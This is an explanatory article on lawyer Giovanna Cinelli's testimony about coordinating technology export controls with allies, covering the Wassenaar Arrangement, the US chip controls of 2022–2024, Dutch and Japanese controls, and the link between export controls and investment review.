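# Giovanna Cinelli on coordinating technology export controls with allies

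## Who Giovanna Cinelli is and how countries agree on export controls

Giovanna Cinelli is an American lawyer who specialises in trade and national security. Export controls are rules that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or people. Her main contributions to the debate over these controls are two written statements to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China. *Giovanna Cinelli Testimony* (2021) argues that the control lists many countries negotiate together come too late for new technology. *Testimony of Giovanna M. Cinelli* (2024) discusses the American chip controls of October 2022 and the burden on companies that must comply with rules the United States made quickly and mostly alone.

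The two complaints are in tension. Waiting for allies leaves the technology free to move in the meantime, but a government that acts alone may write a rule that it soon has to correct and that foreign suppliers need not follow.

### Career and current post

Cinelli was a partner in the Washington office of Morgan Lewis, a large law firm, when she wrote both statements. She had joined from another global firm in May 2017 (Morgan Lewis, 2017) and came to lead its international trade and national security practice. Her clients included defence, aerospace, software and private equity companies, according to *Giovanna M. Cinelli*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography for the 2024 hearing. She advised them on licences, sanctions, export investigations and reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments for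 national security risks. She also negotiated six consent agreements, which settle enforcement cases, with the State Department and appeared as an expert witness on the export regulations, according to the firm's own biography (Morgan Lewis). Alongside her legal career, she served as a Naval Reserve intelligence officer specialising in Soviet submarines.

Since 1992, Cinelli has also served on federal advisory committees, where outsiders tell agencies how their rules work in practice. She belonged to the State Department's Defense Trade Advisory Group from 1992 to 2008, the last two years as vice chair, and rejoined it in 2014. She was also vice chair of a Commerce Department committee on export regulations and procedures until 2001. In 2019, she became a visiting fellow at the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school.

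Cinelli gave both statements in a personal capacity. In 2021 she told the Commission that her views reflected those of no other person or organisation. In 2024 she repeated this, expressly mentioning clients, and Morgan Lewis (2024) also described that appearance as personal. Still, both statements draw largely on the experience of companies that have to classify products and apply for licences, and the 2024 statement discusses their costs at length. The 2021 statement is harder to interpret as advocacy for clients, because in it she asked Congress to let more agencies designate sensitive technologies for CFIUS review, which would probably have meant more scrutiny of the kind of deal her clients make.

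Cinelli has since moved into government. The Department of War's *Giovanna M. Cinelli*, an undated page from the general counsel's office of the renamed Defense Department, lists her as Deputy General Counsel. The Federalist Society's *Giovanna M. Cinelli*, a speaker's page from a conservative legal association, lists her in a post of the same rank at the Department of Homeland Security, above an old biography that still places her at the law firm. The Department of War's page is the better evidence, though she may have held the two posts one after the other. She made neither statement to the Commission on behalf of a government department.

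### From a product to a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes American controls on dual-use items, which are products, software or technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most weapons fall under a separate State Department list, and nuclear goods have their own rules.

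The Commerce Control List is central to the EAR. Its entries describe items by technical characteristics such as performance and function. Each entry has a number and states the reasons for control and the applicable licensing policy. Cinelli notes that most entries come from agreements with other countries.

Before a California company can sell a chip factory in China a machine that etches circuits into silicon wafers, it has to classify the machine under the export regulations. Its engineers compare the machine's performance with the entries for semiconductor production equipment, chiefly 3B001. If the machine meets an entry's description, it takes that entry's number. If it matches no entry on the list, it falls into a catch-all category called EAR99, whose items need a licence only in certain cases. Companies usually classify their products themselves, although they can ask the government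 for a ruling. Every later decision about the sale depends on the classification, so Cinelli compares a mistake in it to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" in the law of evidence, where an illegal search taints whatever the police find through it.

The company next checks the destination. The list's reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, apply to some countries and not others, so the same machine might go to Germany without a licence but need one for China. The company must then check the buyer against the government's lists of restricted parties. The best known is the Entity List, which may cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, for one company and only certain goods for another. The exporter also has to ask what the factory will do with the machine, because a forbidden use can trigger a licence requirement even when the buyer is on no list.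 According to Cinelli, BIS most often cites misclassified products and overlooked restricted parties in its civil cases.

A sale may need no licence, or it may qualify for one of the standing licence exceptions, of which Cinelli counted 17 in 2021. An exporter that meets every condition of an exception can use it without asking for permission. Otherwise, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy give their opinions. BIS starts with a presumption of approval or denial, but it can decide either way. It can refuse an application to ship to an ally, and it can sometimes allow a company on the Entity List to receive goods, for example under a shorter licence with reporting conditions.

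BIS, part of the Commerce Department, can also require a licence for an export without using the list, by writing to a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes one such letter, sent to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The government later authorised release to specific trusted partners.

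Much trade passes through the system without any official seeing it. Cinelli reviewed the classifications that the State Department published between 2010 and 2020 and found that about 84 per cent placed the item under Commerce's rules, and that about 26 per cent of those items were EAR99. One was a plate of 99.95 per cent pure tantalum, which the Interior Department had meanwhile listed as a critical mineral. The figures cover only products that companies chose to submit to the State Department, and Cinelli suspects that they understate the share of EAR99 items. She traces the category's growth to the 1990s, when American policy moved from "deny and delay" to "run faster". The government allowed older technology to be exported, assuming that American industry would stay several generations ahead.

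### Wassenaar and the committee it replaced

Much of the Commerce Control List comes from four international regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and long-range drones, which members agree not to transfer until their governments have reviewed and approved the sale, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods in general, including the etching machine.

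Governments founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 and named it after the Dutch town where they met. It has 42 members, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. They include the United States and its Cold War allies, but also Russia, other former Soviet bloc states, India and South Africa. China is not a member. Any state that meets the criteria may apply, and existing members decide by consensus whether to admit it.

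Changes to the list follow a yearly cycle. A government proposes an entry, technical experts from the member states argue over the wording, and the members adopt the agreed text at a plenary meeting, normally in December. Adoption also requires consensus, so a single objection can block an entry. Wassenaar is not a treaty and compliance is voluntary, so a new entry affects exporters only once their own government writes it into law, which each government does at its own speed.

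Each government also decides for itself which exports to license. Two members can agree that a machine should be on the list, and one can then approve a sale to a Chinese factory that the other would have refused. They exchange information about exports, but neither can overrule the other. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that most of the founders had countries like North Korea and Iran in mind, but Wassenaar designates no state as a target, and its members have never agreed to treat China as one.

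The United States and its allies created the earlier body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. For a time, a related body controlled such exports to China. Most NATO countries belonged to CoCom, and so did Japan. The delegates met in Paris and kept their work largely out of public view, since some governments didn't want to publicize that they were restricting trade. CoCom had no treaty behind it either, but it was much stricter. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell one of the more sensitive items to the Soviet bloc.

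The Soviet Union still obtained restricted technology. In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, and an investigation found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules. It is difficult to say how far the embargo held the Soviet Union back, because the Soviet economy was so bad at absorbing the technology it did obtain. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But Mountain was judging his own programme, and the CIA found soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994.

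### Acting alone, with everyone, or with a few

A unilateral control is one that a single country imposes without matching controls elsewhere. A recent example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security could issue without any other government's agreement. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

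A multilateral control is one that all members of a standing regime have agreed to. In October 2020, for instance, BIS added six emerging technologies to the Commerce Control List because Wassenaar's members had agreed to control them at their December 2019 plenary.

Plurilateral controls lie in between. A smaller group of countries adopts them in parallel, without needing the consent of every member of a regime. The United States and its partners restricted exports to Russia in this way after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland joined the coalition that April. Wassenaar could hardly have imposed these restrictions, since Russia is a member and would have had to consent.

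The vocabulary is fairly new, and people use it inconsistently. Christopher Casey of the Congressional Research Service points out that CoCom had "Multilateral" in its name but would count as plurilateral today (Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*). Cinelli also used the term loosely in 2024, writing of "multilateral" controls when discussing the Netherlands, Japan and four English-speaking allies.

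In ECRA, Congress declared that multilateral controls, those agreed with other countries, are the most effective. Casey gives the two usual reasons. If a buyer can get the same machine from another country, an American refusal achieves little, and the American manufacturer loses the sale to a foreign competitor. But the law also lets the United States act alone. Cinelli describes multilateral controls as the first principle of the EAR, "with the authority to impose unilateral controls when deemed appropriate".

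The foreign direct product rule is a unilateral control that applies the EAR to certain items that foreign companies make outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment. The rule has several versions, but each depends on how the company made the item and where, or to whom, it is going. Suppose the Californian etching machine had gone to a factory in Taiwan instead of China. If the rule covers that kind of machine and the country or company buying the chips made with it, the factory needs a licence from BIS to sell them, even if the chips never enter the United States.

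The penalties are criminal as well as civil. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) warns that a company with no American factory, staff or exports can still face prosecution. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The foreign company's own government may see nothing wrong with the sale, or may have laws that conflict with American export law. Cinelli advised clients who faced such conflicts before she entered government.

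## Cinelli's case that agreed control lists lag behind new technology

Most entries on the Commerce Control List have to wait for an agreement in Wassenaar or another regime. In 2021 Cinelli argued that this wait is a security risk. While governments negotiate, she wrote, the technology stays open to "practically unlimited transfers". At the hearing on 8 September 2021, a commissioner asked her whether anything stopped a private company from sending technology to a foreign party if no agency yet controlled it. She replied, "It's a gap", according to the transcript in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2021* (2021).

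Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017 and testified alongside Cinelli, noted that the United States and its allies have had catch-all controls since the early 1990s. These require a licence even for unlisted technology if the exporter knows it will be used in something such as a missile or a chemical weapon. So "practically unlimited" is somewhat too strong, although Cinelli pointed out that a catch-all rule depends on what the exporter knows, and therefore on how carefully it has checked.

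### Ten months in 2020

Cinelli's example is the six technologies that Wassenaar's members agreed to control in December 2019. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Add Emerging Technologies*, a law firm's summary, lists all six, including:

- machine tools that combine 3D printing with computer-controlled cutting
- software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips
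- technology for finishing the wafers for 5-nanometre chips
- forensic tools that get past the lock on a phone or computer and extract its data
- software for monitoring communications data from telecoms companies

The sixth was sub-orbital craft, according to Pillsbury's *U.S. Commerce Department Implements Multilateral Controls on Six Emerging Technologies*. BIS added all six to the American list on 5 October 2020, almost ten months after the agreement.

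The example doesn't quite fit the argument. Those ten months came after the negotiations had ended, and nothing in Wassenaar's rules stopped Washington from publishing the entries in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security even called this "early implementation" in its *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020). It left the plenary's other decisions to its *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), which came out on 29 March 2021, more than fifteen months after the meeting. The negotiations add to the delay, and a new entry can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late 2024 analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The whole delay is therefore longer than Cinelli's ten months, but the American government could have shortened those ten months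 by itself.

She chose the example mainly for its effect on foreign investment. In 2018 Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) together with ECRA. FIRRMA introduced the first mandatory filings to CFIUS and gave the committee power over certain minority investments, depending partly on whether the American company works with "critical technologies". For new technology, that term's definition relies on ECRA, which requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. A technology that BIS has not yet put on its list may therefore not count as critical for CFIUS. The six became critical technologies with the October rule, as Clifford Chance's *Six New Critical Technologies for CFIUS* (2020) explains.

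Suppose that in June 2020 a Chinese electronics group buys 10 per cent of a Californian start-up that writes mask-design software, and gets a board seat but not control. The software is not yet on the control list, so it doesn't count as critical technology. Unless CFIUS has jurisdiction on other grounds, it can't review the deal, and the parties don't have to notify it. By November the software is on the list and counts as critical technology, so if they close the same deal then, CFIUS can review it and the parties may have to file.

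If the group instead buys the whole start-up in June, CFIUS can review the purchase, because it could already review any deal that gave a foreigner control of an American business, whatever the business made. The parties could usually choose whether to file, but the committee could also ask about deals nobody had reported to it. Robin Cleveland, the Commission's vice chairman, who had sat in on CFIUS cases, asked whether any law kept the committee from seeking information when the Defense Department was worried about a company. "No, not per se", Cinelli answered, but she was still concerned that such inquiries go through the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS and might disagree with Defense. Wolf said he had reviewed about a thousand cases in seven years and had never seen the Treasury refuse such a request.

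That leaves minority stakes, along with takeovers that no agency notices in time. Minority stakes can matter a good deal because an investor with a board seat may learn how a product works without owning much of the company. David Hanke, the Senate aide who had been FIRRMA's main staff architect, described another gap. Congress had left certain joint ventures out of CFIUS's jurisdiction and relied on export controls to deal with them. If the start-up put its software into a joint venture in Shanghai in June 2020, CFIUS would have no say, and the export rules would not list the software.

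### What officials cannot see

Cinelli was also concerned about the EAR99 category, which covers unlisted items. By her figures, it accounted for about 22 per cent of the classifications the State Department published between 2010 and 2020. Besides the tantalum plate, her examples include software that tracks aircraft and drones with a variety of sensors, a tablet for a portable system that neutralises chemical agents, and a master's thesis on the avionics of a liquid-fuelled rocket.

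The label EAR99 doesn't describe an item's performance or possible military use. Most of these items can be exported without a licence, so the only record may be in the exporter's own files, and software and know-how usually don't pass through customs. But EAR99 items also include a program for hobby rocketeers and a tool that turns security scans into Excel workbooks. The figure gives an idea of how much trade is invisible to officials, but little idea of how much of that trade is dangerous.

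BIS did have a tool for new items, a temporary category called 0Y521 that it created in 2012 for things that probably deserved control but had no entry on the control list yet. BIS can place an item there before other governments have agreed to control it, but it needs the consent of other American agencies. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to another entry. Wolf, who invented the category, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that he had wanted a quick remedy in case the government had overlooked something.

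Cinelli said the public record was too thin for her to tell whether 0Y521 had worked. She wanted to know how many items had gone into the category, how many of them were emerging technologies, which entries they later moved to and how many ended up as EAR99. At the hearing she suggested that Commerce immediately use the category for emerging technologies while it decided what to do with them. This option weakens her complaint about multilateral lists, since American law let BIS control a technology during the negotiations. BIS and the other agencies still had to recognise the technology in time and be willing to act, and she conceded that officials must first know what they are looking for.

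Cinelli's written statement ends with questions for further study, including whether emerging technology should be treated as "born restricted". The Atomic Energy Act treats certain nuclear data this way, restricting it from the moment it exists until the government moves it to other controls. In her oral testimony she went further, saying the approach could apply to both export controls and investment review, so that the government would sometimes reverse the usual order and "control while we consider". She later suggested time limits as a compromise, to avoid strangling new technologies.

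The nuclear comparison is limited because nuclear weapons data is a fairly well-defined subject. A rule for emerging technology would have to be clear enough for thousands of software and biotechnology companies to determine whether their work was restricted before anyone knew what it was for. A time limit would reduce the harm from a mistake, but it wouldn't help a company decide whether the rule applied to it.

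She also asked whether the government should change or drop the idea of "dual use", though she didn't propose a replacement. The government's security agencies now rely heavily on commercial technology, so where a product goes may matter more than whether it has a military use.

### Separating the two laws

Cinelli's main remedy was to "disentangle" FIRRMA from ECRA. Commerce would keep its power to identify emerging technologies, but other members of CFIUS could identify them too, and their designations would give the committee jurisdiction over investments. If Congress wouldn't separate the laws, she wanted it to amend FIRRMA to let those agencies designate technologies. In 2018, Congress had already authorised the Defense Department to keep a list of critical technologies. Asked who should take the lead, she named Defense, the military services, the intelligence services and the State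 Department. She also recalled the old Military Critical Technologies List, which Defense had maintained until its funding ran out.

Her best argument for this is that exporting a product differs from selling the company that makes it. An American company that exports a machine keeps its designs, its engineers and its say over what it makes next, but a foreign buyer who acquires the company gets all of these. The government might reasonably approve the sale of a product to a country and still object to a buyer from that country owning the producer. A list written for export decisions may therefore not suit decisions about acquisitions, even if BIS updates it promptly. Hanke agreed that CFIUS's jurisdiction over emerging technology shouldn't depend on multilateral negotiations.

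Wolf had supported the link for the sake of consistency. He argued that if a technology is sensitive enough to trigger a mandatory filing for a minority investment, the government should also control it when there is no investment. Otherwise the company could sell it or give it away. He attributed the slow progress to a shortage of experts and the lack of an agreed meaning of "national security" outside weapons proliferation. He also warned that "uncertainty is death to trade". Cinelli had complained at the hearing about inconsistent rules, and several agencies designating technologies separately could easily produce more of them.

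If Defense had designated mask-design software in January 2020, CFIUS could have reviewed the Chinese group's 10 per cent stake in June. But the start-up could still have sold the group a copy of the program, and so could a Japanese or German company with a similar product. Cinelli's remedy widens American investment review but does not stop exports by American or allied companies. She presented it as a repair to FIRRMA, and it would probably have worked as one.

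### BIS defends the multilateral route

Earlier on the day Cinelli testified, BIS's acting head, Jeremy Pelter, defended the process she would criticise. His defence in *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (Pelter, 2021) relied on the usual objection that foreign suppliers fill the orders American companies have to refuse, and added that the lost revenue would have paid for research.

His main evidence was the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial spacecraft as munitions, while other countries kept them under milder dual-use rules. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005, and companies told BIS that they had lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales opportunities from 2009 to 2012. One called itself "the supplier of last choice". These losses were self-reported, and the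 fall in market share may have had other causes. The case also differs from Cinelli's proposal, which concerned short controls on technology that might not have reached the market. The satellite rules went on for years and covered products that foreign competitors already sold.

Pelter reported that BIS had listed 37 emerging technologies since ECRA, 36 of them through the multilateral regimes. Commissioner Derek Scissors was unimpressed and said that BIS had done "almost nothing" in three years on foundational technologies, the established ones that ECRA also covers. He asked whether action would take one more year or two, but Pelter declined to give a date. Pelter said he would "not back down" from the view that the multilateral route was best. If it failed, BIS would try a smaller group of countries and use unilateral controls as needed. He accepted that unilateral controls can work well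 where the United States controls a choke point, a technology that buyers can't get elsewhere.

On the next panel, Cinelli said that keeping the existing process and citing the difficulty of agreement probably wasn't helping anyone, including industry. Yet one of Pelter's own examples comes close to what Cinelli wanted. BIS put temporary unilateral controls on components for producing tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, while it worked with the Nuclear Suppliers Group on a multilateral control. The permanent entry followed in 2018. Pelter's objection to unilateral controls applies mainly to lasting ones, so it doesn't rule out a stopgap like this. BIS would still need a realistic chance that the other governments would follow.

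### From delay to veto

In 2021, it was still reasonable to expect Wassenaar to eventually agree on a sound proposal. Russia invaded Ukraine the next year and has since used its veto to block updates to the list, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. By 2023, the German research institute SWP was describing a "freeze". An interim control can cover a delay, but it is poorly suited to a veto because the agreement that should replace it may never come.

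Several members then adopted new controls nationally. CSIS dates the French controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors to February 2024 and the British ones to March. Spain followed in August, and the Netherlands and Japan expanded their controls in September. These governments had often supported the same proposals in Wassenaar, but their national lists can differ in wording and coverage. This is a particular problem inside the European Union, where a company could freely move a quantum device from France, which controls it, to a member state that doesn't, and export it from there. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, wanted EU law to include controls that had multilateral support "but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia".

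American and European officials had meanwhile begun to discuss a "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS considers three versions. Expelling Russia is hardly possible, since Wassenaar has no procedure for it and any decision would need Russia's vote. A new regime would avoid Russia's veto, but many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists, and European governments worried that China would see itself as the target. The third option is to keep Wassenaar and ease licensing among countries that adopt matching controls.

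The United States took this last course on 6 September 2024. BIS introduced new controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, with a licence exception for countries that had equivalent controls. For example, an American company can ship a quantum component to Japan under the exception if Japan controls that component in the same way, but not otherwise. Eleven countries initially qualified for the exception on at least some of 24 technologies. BIS no longer had to wait for consensus, and the exception gave allies a reason to adopt the same controls, which Cinelli's plan for CFIUS would not have done.

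The EU took longer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added items to the common list that member states had endorsed but the regimes could not agree on unanimously, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. These EU-only entries form a new "500-series" that includes quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November, after the European Parliament and the member states had had two months to object. That was more than 21 months after France's national controls, over twice the delay Cinelli had complained of, even though Russia had no vote.

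Wassenaar still works to some extent. The same EU update includes changes that its members agreed in 2024, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* (2025), so Russia has evidently let some proposals through. But in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a consultancy's brief from May 2026, Mariani described the regime's practical relevance as declining and national controls as increasingly fragmented. Russia was still a member then and was reportedly using the regime's information exchanges to gather intelligence, which gives the other governments a reason to share less there about the technologies they most want to control.

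## Cinelli on the 2022 chip controls, the Netherlands and Japan

On 7 October 2022, thirteen months after Pelter defended multilateral controls, BIS restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, mostly without matching controls in other countries. Cinelli (2024), in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*, treats this rule and its two revisions as a case study in what goes wrong when the government makes export rules in a hurry. She called the decision "understandable" but disliked the result, even though she had complained in 2021 that agreed lists come too late.

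According to Cinelli, Washington had discussed the changes beforehand with the Netherlands, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It would have preferred to act with them, but the Dutch and Japanese were at "different stages" of developing their policies, so BIS went ahead. Her wording is mild, given that The Diplomat (2023) reported that American officials had tried for months to persuade allies without success. In January 2023 Japan was still consulting its industry and waiting to see what the European Union and South Korea would do. Japan may well have been both unready and reluctant to go first.

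### What the October 2022 rule covered

The chip controls applied to processors for artificial intelligence and supercomputers. They came with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, so a Chinese company that designs such a chip can't simply have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make it and ship it back. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, gave this example three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

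BIS restricted equipment exports according to the chips the receiving plant makes. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives the thresholds: logic chips of 16 nanometres or below, working memory of 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. BIS also created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 3B090, for eleven types of machine that are useful only for chips this advanced. Sales of these machines to Chinese companies faced a presumption of denial, but BIS would consider sales to a South Korean company's plant in China case by case.

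Many other machines can make both older and advanced chips. These machines needed a licence only if the plant made advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could therefore keep buying them without a licence for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre plants.

The rule also restricted Americans, who needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China even when no American product was involved. Estevez admitted that this "surprised a lot of people". He wanted to stop those who made decisions or worked on the production lines, not "the billing clerk", and he promised written guidance. He didn't know how many Americans had already had to leave their jobs.

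Cinelli reports that commenters complained to BIS about vague wording, ineffective controls and practical problems. One practical problem, illustrated by SMIC's plants, is that the seller of an ordinary machine has to find out what a Chinese plant makes, and some plants run old and new production lines side by side. Cinelli told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China had cut off so much data that it was "almost impossible" to decide whether a business partner was legitimate.

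### Two rounds of corrections

BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It moved the new equipment entry, 3B090, into older ones, clarified what Americans could do in China and added some licence requirements. A company that classified a machine for depositing metal films on wafers under 3B090 in 2022 might have had to reclassify it under 3B001 a year later and correct every record that carried the old number.

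Companies still had trouble with the rules, and on 4 April 2024 BIS published a third version to correct the first two. It changed technical thresholds again, expanded the checks exporters had to make and adjusted the licensing policy for some destinations, including Macau. It also reimposed controls on items the earlier versions had excluded or omitted. Cinelli thinks reversals like this are especially hard on industry, universities and supply chains. A company could have read the 2023 rule correctly, begun selling an item, and learned six months later that the item now needed a licence.

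The most serious mistake was probably in the definition of an advanced chip. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had a slower connection but much the same processing power. The 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed criterion and relied mainly on total processing performance. Estevez said in January 2025, in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, "We didn't get the parameter exactly right". Hardly anyone on his team had made a semiconductor, and they learned what to measure by talking to people who had.

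Public comments might have exposed the problem earlier. ECRA requires BIS to invite them before it controls an emerging or foundational technology, but BIS issued the rule under other powers, citing an "urgent need" to counter China. Kevin Wolf told the Commission he found it ironic that BIS had bypassed the emerging technology provision in its first major effort to control such technology unilaterally. But a comment period would also have shown Chinese buyers what to stockpile. Asking more chip engineers in confidence would have carried less of that risk.

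Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment, who testified alongside Cinelli and Wolf, considered the repeated revisions a strength. He argued that starting with a fairly narrow rule and widening it lets officials find the gaps and makes them less likely to do unintended harm. This is a good defence of the new chip definition but a weaker one of dropping a control and then bringing it back, which makes exporters adjust twice.

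Cinelli calls the whole approach "reactive" and says the government is "destined to be behind" because it waits until it has identified a critical problem before writing a rule. That is only partly true of the October 2022 rule and fits the later corrections better. In 2022, BIS was reacting to China's military use of advanced chips, but it restricted AI chips almost two months before ChatGPT was released.

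Cinelli suggested reviving the Military Critical Technologies List and its companion lists to help officials look further ahead. The lists included charts of how advanced various countries were in fields such as hypersonics, and officials compared these charts with the licences already issued to judge whether another sale would make a difference.

In December 2024, after Cinelli's testimony, BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Estevez said that rules once 30 pages long now ran to 250, while his budget had been nearly flat since 2010 apart from money for a new office. His staff had to search by hand to find out what licences BIS had granted for companies on the Entity List. His account supports Cinelli's remark that frequent changes strain the government as well as companies.

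### The case for moving first

Chinese chipmakers were rushing to buy equipment because they expected controls, according to CSIS. Each month of negotiation would therefore have let more American machines into China. Washington also wanted to show that it would bear any costs it asked allies to bear. Estevez told CNAS that he kept hearing that the United States should have "skin in the game", and he called the October rule a "down payment". He said the rule had not surprised any ally.

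The plan depended on how quickly foreign competitors could replace the American machines. Estevez said that only American companies made the 11 or so types. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace them on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Before October 2022, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan had little reason to spend billions competing with American firms in these niches. Once American firms were shut out of much of the Chinese market, that investment might have become worthwhile.

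The United States reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding", with the Dutch and Japanese governments in late January 2023, less than four months after the rule. Both governments would keep their companies from filling the gap the Americans had left. They would also restrict advanced lithography machines, a field their companies dominate. Harrell concluded that some allies, for domestic political reasons, won't act until they see that the United States has done so. He added the condition that Washington must be talking to them and have a plausible plan for bringing them in.

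The agreement supports the government's case, but stockpiling is an argument both for and against acting first. Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. Harrell noted that Chinese companies apparently sped up their purchases before these rules took effect, and he cited a Bloomberg report that China had bought a near-record $40 billion of chipmaking equipment. By acting first, Washington stopped many American sales but also alerted Chinese buyers, who could still order from the Netherlands and Japan. A joint start date might have prevented some of this stockpiling, but American companies would have gone on selling during the talks, and the talks might have failed without the October rule.

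### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

Cinelli dates the Dutch and Japanese controls to mid-2024, which must be a slip, since she was writing in May 2024. Japan's took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands' on 1 September 2023.

Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list, for steps such as cleaning wafers, depositing films, lithography, etching and inspection. The shorter Dutch list covered certain deposition machines and ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print through a film of water. Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch required a licence for exports to any country outside the EU, while Japan made licensing easier for 42 countries and regions. The American rule targeted China and restricted plants and people as well as listed machines.

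The Netherlands had refused to license sales of ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China since 2019. It could do this because they were on the Wassenaar list, which did not include immersion machines. The list covered a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if a formula showed that it could print features of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres. The formula multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides the result by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles from which the lens gathers light. Immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 50 nanometres, just above the limit. The formula does not account for the finer patterns a chipmaker can print by exposing the same layer several times.

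Because Russia could veto any correction, the Dutch had to use national powers under EU law. CSIS expected them to rely on a clause about weapons of mass destruction, and thought Washington had stressed China's nuclear and missile programmes partly to remind them that they could use it. The Dutch used a different article, which allows national controls for reasons of public security.

The Dutch and American rules didn't match at first. The Dutch left out two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over such machines if they were going to advanced Chinese plants, however little American content they had. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of both models, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment. Japan's additions of September 2024 included electron microscopes for examining chips. The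 United States also made a concession, exempting equipment exported from the Netherlands or Japan from its new foreign direct product rules of December 2024.

In June 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that his government was lobbying that same week against a bill that would let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China. Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that Sjoerdsma said in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China.

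### AUKUS as a model

Cinelli's recommendations to Congress start from AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Congress had legislated to ease export licensing among the three. Cinelli thought that it could build on this framework to authorise:

- one control list for all agencies, combining the Commerce, State and nuclear lists
- one list of restricted parties
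- more information for industry about restricted parties and the companies they own
- simpler licensing, with reasons given for each decision

These are mostly domestic reforms, which Washington could adopt without asking any ally. They would make compliance easier, but they would have done little to get the Netherlands and Japan to join the controls sooner.

As an example of the confusion, Cinelli told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the government had at least 15 definitions of artificial intelligence, spread across acts of Congress, the White House science office and the Commerce Department. Without a shared definition, agencies will struggle to tell a company whether its product is controlled.

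Wolf had spent seven years in the Obama administration trying to create a single control list and a single licensing agency, and said he had got "most of the way". Cinelli wanted a single list but not a single agency, because her time in naval intelligence had made her wary of groupthink and she valued the different views that Commerce and State bring to a case.

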